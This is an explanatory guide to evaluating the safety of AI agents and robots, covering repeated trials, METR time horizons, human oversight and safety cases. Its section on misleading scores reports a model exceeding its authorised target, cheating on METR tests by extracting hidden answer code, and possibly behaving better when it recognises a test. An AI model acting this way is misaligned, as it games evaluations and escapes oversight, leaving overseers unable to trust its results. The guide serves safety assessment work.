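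The difference matters when a team sets the operating domain, because the team can exclude kinds of job on which an agent always fails, but not failures that happen at random. For unsafe actions, the team should count a task as failed if any of its k runs is unsafe. Six repeats are too few for this. If an agent does something dangerous in one run out of twenty, six repeats would reveal it only about a quarter of the time, while sixty would reveal it about 95% of the time.

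### What time horizons measure

METR uses its tasks to estimate a model's time horizon. It measures the length of each task by how long a human expert takes, then fits a curve relating length to the model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts an 80% chance. Neither horizon measures how long an agent can safely work alone.

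A model's time horizon at 50% success can be far longer than its horizon at higher success rates. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%. A curve of the same shape through those two points would reach 99% at about nine seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could change the estimate. Nine seconds is only an illustration, but it shows how little we can infer from a 50% horizon about the reliability that safety requires.

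The estimates are also uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that by April METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its task suite and test software in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models were the same.

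METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In 2023, GPT-4 could finish tasks that take a person four minutes.

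The models did worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. This matters for the dental agent, which may have to judge whether a slow service justifies a risky repair during opening hours.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the original tasks were too unlike real work to support broad conclusions. He cites limitations that METR itself lists, including that computers score every task, no other agents are involved, and few tasks penalize a mistake. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal OpenAI and Google records show much shorter horizons for real research work.

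Despite these criticisms, time-horizon results are good evidence that agents can now attempt much longer jobs. That is a reason to grade agents more strictly, because a longer job gives them more opportunities to do harm before anyone checks. But a time horizon isn't evidence that an agent will do the job safely.

### Tests that count unsafe actions

Safety benchmarks measure harmful behaviour directly. Zhang and colleagues' test and *CAPSafe* cover household robots, and Ji and colleagues' test covers software agents. All three are better for comparing models than for predicting accidents, because researchers built them around dangers or ambiguities.

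OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures how often it goes beyond its authorised target. A security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face informed the evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model run without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

A fall from 48% to zero is encouraging, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of independent trials. With zero in 50 trials, the upper bound on the true rate would be about 6%; with zero in 3,000, it would be 0.1%. OpenAI was also testing its own product. A buyer should ask how many different tasks the test included and whether Astra had production safeguards that Sol lacked.

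The dental company can copy the design, for example by telling the agent to restore a backup that doesn't exist or to fix a fault on a server it has no permission to change. The agent should report that the job is impossible. A team that tests only achievable jobs won't find out whether the agent looks for another password when it lacks permission.

### When good scores mislead

A faulty test set can make a score meaningless. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems with automatic checks. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had checks that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty checks lower a score and prior exposure raises it, but the two errors may not cancel out.

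A safety check that accepts a dangerous plan is worse than one that rejects a safe plan, because people rarely investigate a pass. Before using a check, the team should confirm that it accepts a plan they know is safe and rejects one they know is unsafe. Someone should also read a sample of the passes, because a person would notice a pill box on the floor even if the check counts only what is left on the table.

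An agent can also cheat. METR (2026) defines this as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task as intended. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of its 50% time horizon depended on how it scored such runs:

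| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of these values a robust measurement. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

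To prevent this, a team can keep the answers and the scoring program where the agent can't reach them, and decide how to score cheating before the test starts. Software can flag suspicious runs for people to review, as METR's does. Discarding these runs would be a serious mistake when making a safety claim, because an agent that breaks into the scoring program during a test has shown how it might treat the dental company's access controls. The team should record a safety failure even if the agent also finished the job.

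It is harder to detect an agent that recognises the test and behaves better than it would in use. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. The model's open misbehaviour partly reassured METR because OpenAI had detected and reported it. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, because the model might have learned to avoid detection.

A model that misbehaves less in tests may be safer, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. The test score alone can't distinguish the two explanations, so the team needs other evidence. It can build tests from real past jobs, hide some of them among ordinary work during the supervised trial, and compare the agent's behaviour there with its behaviour in obviously artificial tests. METR thinks that ruling out evasion takes deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a customer won't have.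 The dental company should therefore rely most on limits that work whether or not the agent thinks it is being tested, such as a backup account whose password the agent has never held.

Simulators can also mislead by leaving things out. A simulated warehouse floor may have the same grip everywhere, while the real one is slippery with dust near the loading bay. The team should use the simulator to predict stopping distances, then measure them on the real floor with the same loads. If the simulator predicts 1.2 metres and the robot takes 1.5, the team has to correct the simulator and repeat every test that depended on braking. The best scenarios to recreate physically are those in which the simulated robot only just stopped in time. The dental agent's simulator needs similar checks if its simulated on-call engineer always answers within a minute, even at night.

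### What to pass before release

An agent that renames photo files needs only an afternoon of testing if the originals are safe. The owner can run it on copied folders that include duplicate names, odd characters and missing dates. Even after thirty varied runs without a mistake, the failure rate could still be nearly 10%, which is tolerable when the owner can undo any mistake. The owner should always test restoring the originals, because the agent's low grade depends on it.

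The dental agent, with its original permissions, should pass every stage in the first table. In the sandbox, the company should attack each limit separately, for example with 3,000 varied attempts to make the agent delete records that have no verified backup. The outside assessor should also write vague instructions and impossible jobs that the agent's developers have never seen, and each should be run enough times to expose occasional lapses. During the supervised trial, the company should count a failure whenever an engineer refuses one of the agent's commands, even though no harm followed.

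The home robot needs the same tests, with dummies instead of children and water instead of hot oil until the supervised trial. Its limited release should start in homes where someone can reach the stop button.

Completing many jobs without a failure isn't enough to justify releasing either agent. If the dental agent handles 200 jobs at five practices without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is still about 1.5%, which is far too high for any action that could permanently erase patients' records. If the company can't show that a separate mechanism would prevent that loss, it should remove the agent's permission to take such actions instead of running another 200 jobs.

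## Setting human oversight

A company that wants to let an agent keep a risky permission can have a person oversee the agent to prevent harm. The person can approve each action beforehand, approve the whole plan and let the agent carry it out, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review its work afterwards. All four take up working time, and some prevent much less harm than they appear to.

### Four ways to involve a person

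| Arrangement | Where mistakes do little harm | Where mistakes do great harm |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Can take more time than the agent saves | Suits rare actions that nobody can undo, but people stop reading when there are hundreds |
| Approve the plan | Worth doing for long jobs, because it catches a misunderstanding before the agent wastes a day | Shows the person how the steps combine, but the agent may depart from the plan later |
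| Watch and interrupt | Rarely worth anyone's full attention | Stops only harm that develops slowly |
| Review afterwards | Usually enough, because someone can undo the mistakes | Comes too late for the first victim, but may prevent a second |

An engineer who approves the dental agent's commands one at a time can miss harmful combinations, such as emptying the backup store and later deleting the old records, just as a filter that checks single commands can. A plan that lists both steps gives the engineer a better chance of noticing the combination.

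Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the role the user plays:

1. **Operator.** The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. **Collaborator.** The user and the agent plan together and divide the tasks, and the user can take over at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent leads and asks the user for preferences and expert advice.
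4. **Approver.** The agent asks only when it gets stuck or is about to do something consequential.
5. **Observer.** The user can read the agent's logs and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels above for grading companies' own agents. It traces such scales back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea machines remotely. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from ability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple program has a lot if it runs calculations unattended all day.

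They consider level 1 suitable for high-stakes expert work and level 4 for work with many minor decisions. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, except in sealed test environments or when the information is so complex that the user would only introduce errors. They warn that a level 4 agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential. The dental company can avoid relying on the agent's judgement by setting the database to block any deletion without an engineer's approval.

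A single level for the whole agent is too coarse for safety. The dental agent could restart servers at level 5, release new versions at level 4, and delete data at level 1, which means only when an engineer tells it to.

### The timing test

A person who is watching an agent can prevent harm only if it develops more slowly than the whole response takes:

time until harm > time to notice + time to decide + time to send the command + time to stop

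Suppose a remote supervisor watching a warehouse robot's camera takes two seconds to notice a packer stepping out and one second to decide. The command takes 0.3 seconds to arrive and the robot takes one second to brake, so the response takes 4.3 seconds. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels almost five metres before it starts braking. If the packer is two metres away, only the scanner can prevent the collision.

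The times below are assumptions, but they show how the result can differ between hazards of the same agent:

| Event | Time until harm | Time a person needs | Can the person prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warehouse robot approaches a packer two metres away | 1.3 seconds | 4.3 seconds | No |
| The warehouse robot stops across a fire exit | Until someone needs the exit | A few minutes | Usually |
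| The home robot puts a hot pan beside the grandson | 2 seconds | 10 seconds for the woman to cross the kitchen | No |
| The home robot locks up the evening tablets at five o'clock | 3 hours | A minute if the woman notices, or until morning if only the carer checks | Only if the woman notices |
| The dental agent deletes the live database at night | Seconds | 15 minutes for the on-call engineer | Not by watching |
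| The dental agent sends a faulty release to five practices, then waits an hour | 1 hour before it reaches the others | 15 minutes | Yes, for the other 395 practices |

Noticing often takes a human overseer the longest, particularly when they are asleep or busy. An approval step avoids this problem because the agent has to wait for an answer, however long that takes.

Designers can also give people more time. If the database keeps deleted records recoverable for a week, someone who reviews the deletions every day can still prevent permanent loss, though they can't undo a leak.

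### One supervisor and twenty robots

Suppose one remote supervisor looks after 20 warehouse robots. Each robot needs help about once an hour, perhaps because a pallet is blocking its aisle, and each request takes two minutes to handle. The requests take up about 40 minutes of every hour, which seems to leave the supervisor enough spare time.

But the requests won't arrive at neat three-minute intervals. If they arrive at random, about two in three will find the supervisor already busy. For requests that all take the same time to handle, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait:

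average wait = handling time × u / (2 × (1 − u))

Here u is the share of time the supervisor is busy. With 20 robots, u is two-thirds and the average wait is two minutes. With 27 robots, u is 0.9 and the average wait is nine minutes. With 30 robots, handling the requests would take up the supervisor's whole hour. The formula slightly overstates the waits, because a robot that is waiting doesn't make another request.

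Waits are longer when requests have a common cause. If the wireless network fails briefly and all 20 robots ask for help when it returns, the last one waits 38 minutes and the average wait is 19 minutes. Every robot therefore needs a fallback state in which it can safely remain that long, and the team can't rely on a request for help to protect against urgent danger. It also helps if the supervisor's screen puts the most serious request first and groups those with the same cause.

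After answering requests, the supervisor has 20 minutes left in each hour to watch 20 robots, or one minute per robot. A company that calls this continuous supervision is exaggerating.

Approvals can overload an engineer in the same way. If a software agent runs 3,000 commands in an hour, approving them at five seconds each would take more than four hours.

### How well people watch

People tend to rely too much on automated systems, which is known as automation bias. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) summarises research that distinguishes two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. In a commission error, the person follows the system's bad advice despite evidence against it. For example, an engineer makes a commission error by approving a deletion because the agent reports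 a backup, even though the backup store is visibly empty.

The best-documented failure of a human supervisor happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

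The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact and needed 2.1 seconds to stop, so an operator who waited for the software to recognise the danger could not have stopped in time. Uber had also programmed the car to hold back emergency braking for one second, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms and partly to let the operator take over. If the operator had been watching the road, she would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and the NTSB concluded that she would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about one second before the impact.

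The operator had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber had rewarded her performance a few months before the crash. The NTSB cites research showing that people detect failures less well when failures are rare, so improving an agent can make the person overseeing it less effective. Uber had made this problem worse by removing the second operator about five months before the crash, and its supervisors rarely checked video from the driver-facing camera. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, installed a camera system that sends an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds, and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. The NTSB called these changes a start but did not measure how many more dangers operators caught as a result.

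Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

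Anthropic was arguing for its own product, since it was making the automatic check the default. The testers also had nothing at stake in the test environment, and an engineer responsible for two million patients' records might read more carefully. But the gap is very large. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, which alone proves little because most commands are harmless. They reject 39% of the plans it presents, which is more informative because it suggests that they read the plans and think about them. The rejections are good evidence of attention but weaker evidence of safety, because someone may reject a plan over a matter of taste. Anthropic does not report how often people catch dangerous steps hidden in plans.

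People may also switch off approval requests if they get too many. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed the requests or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Blockchain News, citing an Anthropic study, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they step in when something seems unusual. This is a sensible way to supervise code that someone can restore, but a user can't interrupt in time if a command does its damage in a second.

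### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider, which puts the system on the market, can build the measures into it or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reproduce the full text. As appropriate and proportionate, it requires that the people in charge of oversight can:

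- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for uses such as law enforcement. Recital 73, an explanatory passage that DATUREX reproduces, adds that systems should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints they can't override, and that overseers need the competence, training and authority for the role. An on-call engineer who needs a manager's permission to stop the dental agent lacks that authority.

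Article 14 may not apply directly to either the dental agent, which probably isn't high-risk, or the warehouse robot, whose manufacturer would meet any high-risk duties through machinery law. It is still a useful list, but it sets no minimum number of mistakes an overseer must catch and no time limit for catching them.

Standards are supposed to supply some of that detail. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on subjects including human oversight, according to its *General FAQ*. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft standard, divides oversight into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review afterwards. It has clauses on reaction time, overload, testing for automation bias, and cases in which a person can't intervene in real time. DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026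 for public comment until 7 October. Manufacturers can't rely on the standard to show legal compliance until it is final and the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

There is also a draft of international guidance, ISO/IEC 42105, which DIN's *Information technology* (2025) dates to November 2025.

### Testing the overseers

An auditor can check oversight with a list, confirming for example that there is a stop button and that staff have had training. Langer and colleagues warn that such checklists, though efficient, don't show that oversight works. Uber's car had brakes, a trained operator, a ban on phones and a camera facing the operator, so it could have passed a simple checklist on the day of the crash.

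The alternative is to measure whether people detect bad outputs and intervene correctly. Langer and colleagues point out that this takes time and expertise, and that results from one workplace may not apply to another. They suggest combining the two approaches, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. A high-harm agent needs the experiment even if the checklist gives a clear answer, because its safety case may depend on the person overseeing it.

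In a planted-fault test, the tester inserts dangerous requests into ordinary work and counts how many the overseer refuses. Anthropic's experiment did this safely by only displaying the dangerous command on the screen, so approving it didn't run it. For the dental agent, the faults might include a deletion without a backup, a release to all the practices at once, and a harmless-looking plan with one bad step in the middle.

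The test faults should be rare and appear late in the shift as well as early. If one request in five is dangerous, the engineer reviewing them will soon become suspicious of all of them, and the catch rate will be much higher than in normal work. The tester also has to count how many safe requests the engineer refuses, because an engineer could catch every fault by refusing every request.

If an engineer catches all of 30 independent planted faults, we can be 95% confident that the true catch rate for such faults is at least 90%. If the engineer catches 27, the true rate could be as low as 76% at the same confidence level. A team can use these figures to decide how much to rely on the approval step. At a 90% catch rate, the step lets through one dangerous request in ten, while at Anthropic's 13.6% it lets through more than eight in ten. If the team hasn't measured the catch rate, it makes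 sense not to count the step as a safeguard.

In a stop drill, a tester stages a problem without warning and measures the time from its first visible sign until the agent reaches a safe state. The team should compare the slowest responses, not the average, with the time available. Some drills should take place at night, when the supervisor is busy, or when the network connection has failed. Someone also has to check that the agent stopped in a safe state and not, for example, halfway through restructuring a database.

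Feng and colleagues propose a different test, which measures how much help an agent needs to finish a task. A standby user gives the agent more and more help until it succeeds. This test can't replace planted faults because it doesn't measure whether the user would notice a dangerous command.

### Does the person prevent harm or take the blame?

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. He argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security, make flawed systems look acceptable, and shift responsibility from agencies and vendors to the systems' operators. His argument suggests that when an engineer approves 300 of a planning agent's commands a night, the approvals mainly serve to shift blame from the company to the engineer.

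The Tempe investigation partly supports him. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Yet Uber had designed a car that depended on constant attention from one person, although decades of research had shown that people do this badly.

The reply is that these failures come from badly placed oversight. Most people who skim their fiftieth permission request may still read a plan, as the 39% rejection rate suggests. People also know things the agent doesn't. The woman knows which box holds her evening tablets, and an engineer may know that a practice is moving its records that weekend. Asking about either takes a few seconds and could prevent a harm that no speed limit or formal rule would.

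Green's criticism is persuasive where a person has too little time, too many requests or no real power to refuse. The reply is more convincing for a few decisions that pass the timing test and depend on something the person knows. It still needs better evidence, because developers have published far more about how often people approve requests than about how much harm those people prevent. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to support any proposed human oversight with empirical evidence, before the public reviews and approves the decision. A private company can adopt part of this by measuring how often its overseers catch problems before release and giving the results to the independent assessor.

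The company should also decide in advance who is responsible when the overseer had no realistic chance to act. If a command can erase the database in two seconds and the company relied on an engineer to notice it, whoever approved that arrangement is at fault.

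## Writing the safety case and judging it

By the time an agent is ready for release, its team has a hazard list, design limits, test results and measurements of how well people oversee it, often spread over dozens of files. The safety case sets out the reasoning that connects this material, so that whoever decides on the release can see how it justifies approval.

A safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). An argument of that size is hard to follow in ordinary prose, so many engineers draw it as a diagram.

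### Goal Structuring Notation

The most widely used way to draw a case is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. A GSN diagram is a tree with four main elements:

- A **goal** is a claim that is either true or false, such as "the robot stops before it hits a person".
- A **strategy** explains how the author has split a goal into smaller ones, for example by taking each hazard separately.
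- **Context** gives the conditions in which the goal is supposed to hold, or defines a term in it.
- A **solution** points to a piece of evidence, such as a test report.

The author can also record assumptions, and can put a hollow diamond under any goal that still lacks an argument.

*GSN Community Standard Version 1* (Origin Consulting (York), 2011) sets out a six-step method for building the tree from the top down. The person writing the safety case states a goal, defines the terms and conditions it depends on, chooses a strategy, and records the basis for that strategy. They then write the smaller goals and repeat the process until each goal is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly.

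The finished tree shows which evidence supports which claim, but not how strongly. A set of 20 braking tests and a set of 3,000 each appear as one circle. The current standard, SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021), therefore has an extension for confidence arguments. The person writing the safety case marks a link in the tree as an *assurance claim point* and writes a separate argument for trusting that link. The link may join a goal to its smaller goals, its context or its evidence.

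### A case for the warehouse robot

This shortened case covers the warehouse robot in its two halls. The documents are invented, and indentation replaces the arrows of a diagram. The letters stand for goals (G), context (C), assumptions (A), strategies (S) and solutions (Sn).

- **G1.** The robot is safe enough to carry shelves in the two halls of this building.
  - **C1.** Both halls have dry floors and working lights. Everyone inside has had training, and a locked gate keeps lorry drivers out.
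  - **C2.** For collisions, "safe enough" means that a robot fails to stop for a person no more than once in a million hours. Other risks must be as low as reasonably practicable.
  - **S1.** Argue separately for each scenario in the hazard list.
    - **G2.** The robot stops before it hits someone who steps into its path.
      - **A1.** People walk at up to 1.6 metres per second, and step in front of a given robot no more than once in a thousand hours.
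      - **G3.** The scanner detects a person at four metres. **Sn1:** detection trials with people standing, crouching and carrying boxes.
      - **G4.** The robot needs at most 3.6 metres to stop for someone walking towards it. **Sn2:** braking tests with a full load on the real floor.
      - **G5.** The scanner, wiring and brakes together meet performance level d. **Sn3:** analysis of component failures.
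      - **G6.** The robot fails to stop in no more than one in a thousand encounters. **Sn4:** log of 3,000 staged encounters with a dummy, with no failures.
    - **G7.** The shelf doesn't tip over when the robot brakes in a turn. **Sn5:** tilt tests with the tallest permitted load.
    - **G8.** The robot never blocks a fire exit. *No argument yet:* the team hasn't decided what happens if a robot breaks down in front of one.

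The distance in G4 is the 3.28 metres calculated earlier plus 0.31 metres for the tenth of a second between checks. Multiplying the rates in A1 and G6 gives the limit in C2. G5 and G6 are both needed because staged encounters can test whether the scanner detects a crouching packer, but four days of them can't show what three years of wear will do to a relay, which requires a separate analysis.

The route planner is not part of the argument for G2, but it matters for G7 and G8 because it chooses how fast the robot turns and where it waits. The team has no case for G1 until it has an argument for G8.

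Several links here need a confidence argument. Splitting the problem by hazard supports G1 only if the hazard list is good enough, so the team has to describe who reviewed the list and what they added. The context in C1 holds only if people keep a gate locked. For G6, the team has to show how varied and realistic the 3,000 encounters were.

### What a fuller case has to cover

An experienced reviewer would quickly notice what the warehouse case leaves out, such as maintenance, an attack on the order system, or staff who learn to stop a robot by throwing a glove in front of it. UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating autonomous products published in 2020, exists largely to prevent such omissions. It calls for a case with explicit claims, arguments and evidence, covering the product's whole life and everyone it might affect, including people who misuse it. It provides long lists of points to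 consider rather than setting a number of test miles or a pass mark. The team must address some of these points, may skip others if they can't apply to the product or if it gives a good reason, and can treat the rest as optional. The standard also calls for an independent assessment and for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the claims still hold in use.

Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, credit UL 4600 with making safety cases best practice for autonomous vehicles. They find that teams still struggle to write them because the vehicles and their surroundings are complicated, the technology is new, and several regulations and standards apply at once. Their framework supplies argument templates and strategies to start from.

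The University of York's BIG argument, short for balanced, integrated and grounded, is meant to join up work that different specialists do separately. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, build one case from four arguments:

- The **ethics argument** weighs safety against values such as privacy and fairness, and justifies the trade-offs to the people affected or their representatives. A bathroom camera might help the home robot notice a fall, but the woman may reasonably refuse to have one.
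- The **system argument** covers the whole machine or service and the people around it, using SACE.
- The **purpose-specific model argument** covers a model trained for one job, such as detecting pedestrians, using AMLAS.
- The **general-purpose model argument** covers models such as large language models, using evaluations, independent audits and deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.

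The four arguments have to connect. In one example, a learned system recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. The doctors claim that it won't needlessly recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure is already high. That claim depends on whether the developers penalised such recommendations in training, so the clinical and technical arguments need to refer to each other.

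Habli and colleagues also insist that a general-purpose model can't cause harm on its own, because harm depends on the system and society around it. For the dental company, a model developer's safety report can therefore fill only one of the four parts. The report couldn't show that the booking service's backups are protected from the agent.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* starts from how AI differs from the machines that engineers first wrote safety cases for. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, point out that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Testers often have no agreed right answer to compare its output with. A supplier may also change a model without telling the companies that build on it, so the system in use no longer matches the one the safety case describes.

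Their framework classifies claims, arguments and evidence, and offers reusable patterns for four recurring problems: abilities that emerge during evaluation, judging a system when there is no right answer to check against, frequent updates, and deciding whether a risk is below a threshold. When there is no right answer, for example, the dental company could argue that the agent makes no more harmful changes than the engineers who did the job before. Lee and colleagues warn that such baselines are often people or systems that nobody certified. If the old engineers lost data twice a year, matching them would be weak evidence that the agent is safe.

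Lee and colleagues tried their approach on an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts, and Habli and colleagues illustrate theirs with examples from several industries. Neither the trial nor the examples can show that safety cases built this way prevent more accidents. A template also makes it easy to fill every box with something plausible, so the quality of the review matters more when the author has used one.

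### Looking for reasons to doubt it

Yu and colleagues describe a four-stage review that the GSN researcher Tim Kelly devised and the GSN standard uses. The reviewer first works out what the argument is, then checks that the author has used the notation correctly, then checks that the case contains enough detail to judge, and only then tries to defeat the argument. Reviewers who have to find the argument in hundreds of pages may never reach the fourth stage and may comment mostly on presentation. A reviewer with limited time should therefore choose the claim whose failure would hurt people most and trace it down to the evidence, opening each document on the way. For the warehouse robot, that means following G1 through G2 to the log of staged encounters.

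At each step the reviewer looks for **defeaters**, specific reasons for doubting a claim or its evidence. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a report that a robot bumped a packer last month. An *undercutting* defeater removes the reason for believing the claim without showing that it is false. For instance, if every detection trial took place at noon, the scanner may still work in low sun, but nobody has tested whether it does.

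| Part of the case | Possible defeater | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| C1, the locked gate | Drivers prop it open in hot weather | Visit unannounced and read the gate's records |
| A1, how often people step out | The team counted only hard stops | Recount from a week of video |
| S1, the hazard list | Nobody on the night shift saw it | Ask them what goes wrong at night |
| Sn1, detection trials | The trials all took place at noon | Repeat them at sunrise |
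| Sn4, staged encounters | The team repeated 100 situations 30 times each | Count the situations and recalculate |

Some defeaters weaken a safety case far more than others. Suppose the video shows that people step in front of each robot once a day, not once in a thousand hours. The scanner and its test results are unchanged, so the 3,000 clean encounters still support a limit of one failure in a thousand. But at one encounter a day, that limit allows one failure in 24,000 hours, about 42 times the rate in C2. With fifty robots running continuously, somebody could be hit as often as every 20 days.

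To rate the evidence, the reviewer asks how directly it bears on the claim, how many independent results it contains, who collected it, and whether the tested robot had the same software and brakes as the one on sale. A supplier's braking test on clean concrete might be excellent work and still be poor evidence for G4. The reviewer also has to assess the context, and can check it only by going to the building.

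*Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) turns this kind of review into a three-stage method for driverless taxis and lorries. Assessors trace a developer's arguments to cases that other experts have already reviewed, such as the Open Autonomy framework, and use a structured process to rate the quality of the evidence. Wagner applied the method to cases from several developers while they were still developing their vehicles, so that they could fix gaps early. Tracing should be good at finding missing branches of an argument, because the assessor can compare it with the reference case, but it can't reveal a hazard that the reference case also lacks. Wagner helped write the Open Autonomy framework, so it would be useful for other assessors to try the method with a different reference.

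Yu and colleagues concluded that language models can assist human reviewers of safety cases but can't yet replace them. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, used the rules to write prompts, and had four models review cases from healthcare, car-making and computing. They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found and described real faults, but they sometimes invented things, and some of their comments were too general for an author to act on.

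All four models are now old, and newer ones would probably write better reviews. But a model that reads only the safety case can't detect that drivers prop the gate open, because the author didn't know this and so didn't include it. It makes sense to have a model check references and notation and look for contradictions between documents, so that the human reviewer has more time to inspect the warehouse.

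### Cases that confirm what everyone believes

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible for it had treated it as paperwork. They had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for decades. He also criticised GSN, because starting a diagram with "the aircraft is acceptably safe" encourages its author to fill in support for a conclusion that everyone has already accepted. Consultants were also producing charts several yards long that nobody could use to think about safety.

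Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, made a related argument in 2011 that people who have to show a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and give less weight to evidence that it isn't. She would rather have them try to show that it is unsafe.

Defenders of safety cases accept much of this. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that a case can turn into a bureaucratic exercise, and that industries adopt safety cases because the idea seems sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works. Britain's nuclear industry adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale fire, and the offshore oil industry did so after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. But both industries changed many other things at the same time, so we can't tell from their later records whether safety cases work. Defenders argue that a good case makes people think continually about risk and opens their reasoning to criticism.

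Defeaters partly answer Leveson's criticism because they make the search for faults part of the method. How well this works depends on who does the searching, since a team that writes its own defeaters will tend to choose ones it can answer. A buyer can ask how many defeaters came from outside the team and what the team changed as a result, and should be suspicious if it changed nothing.

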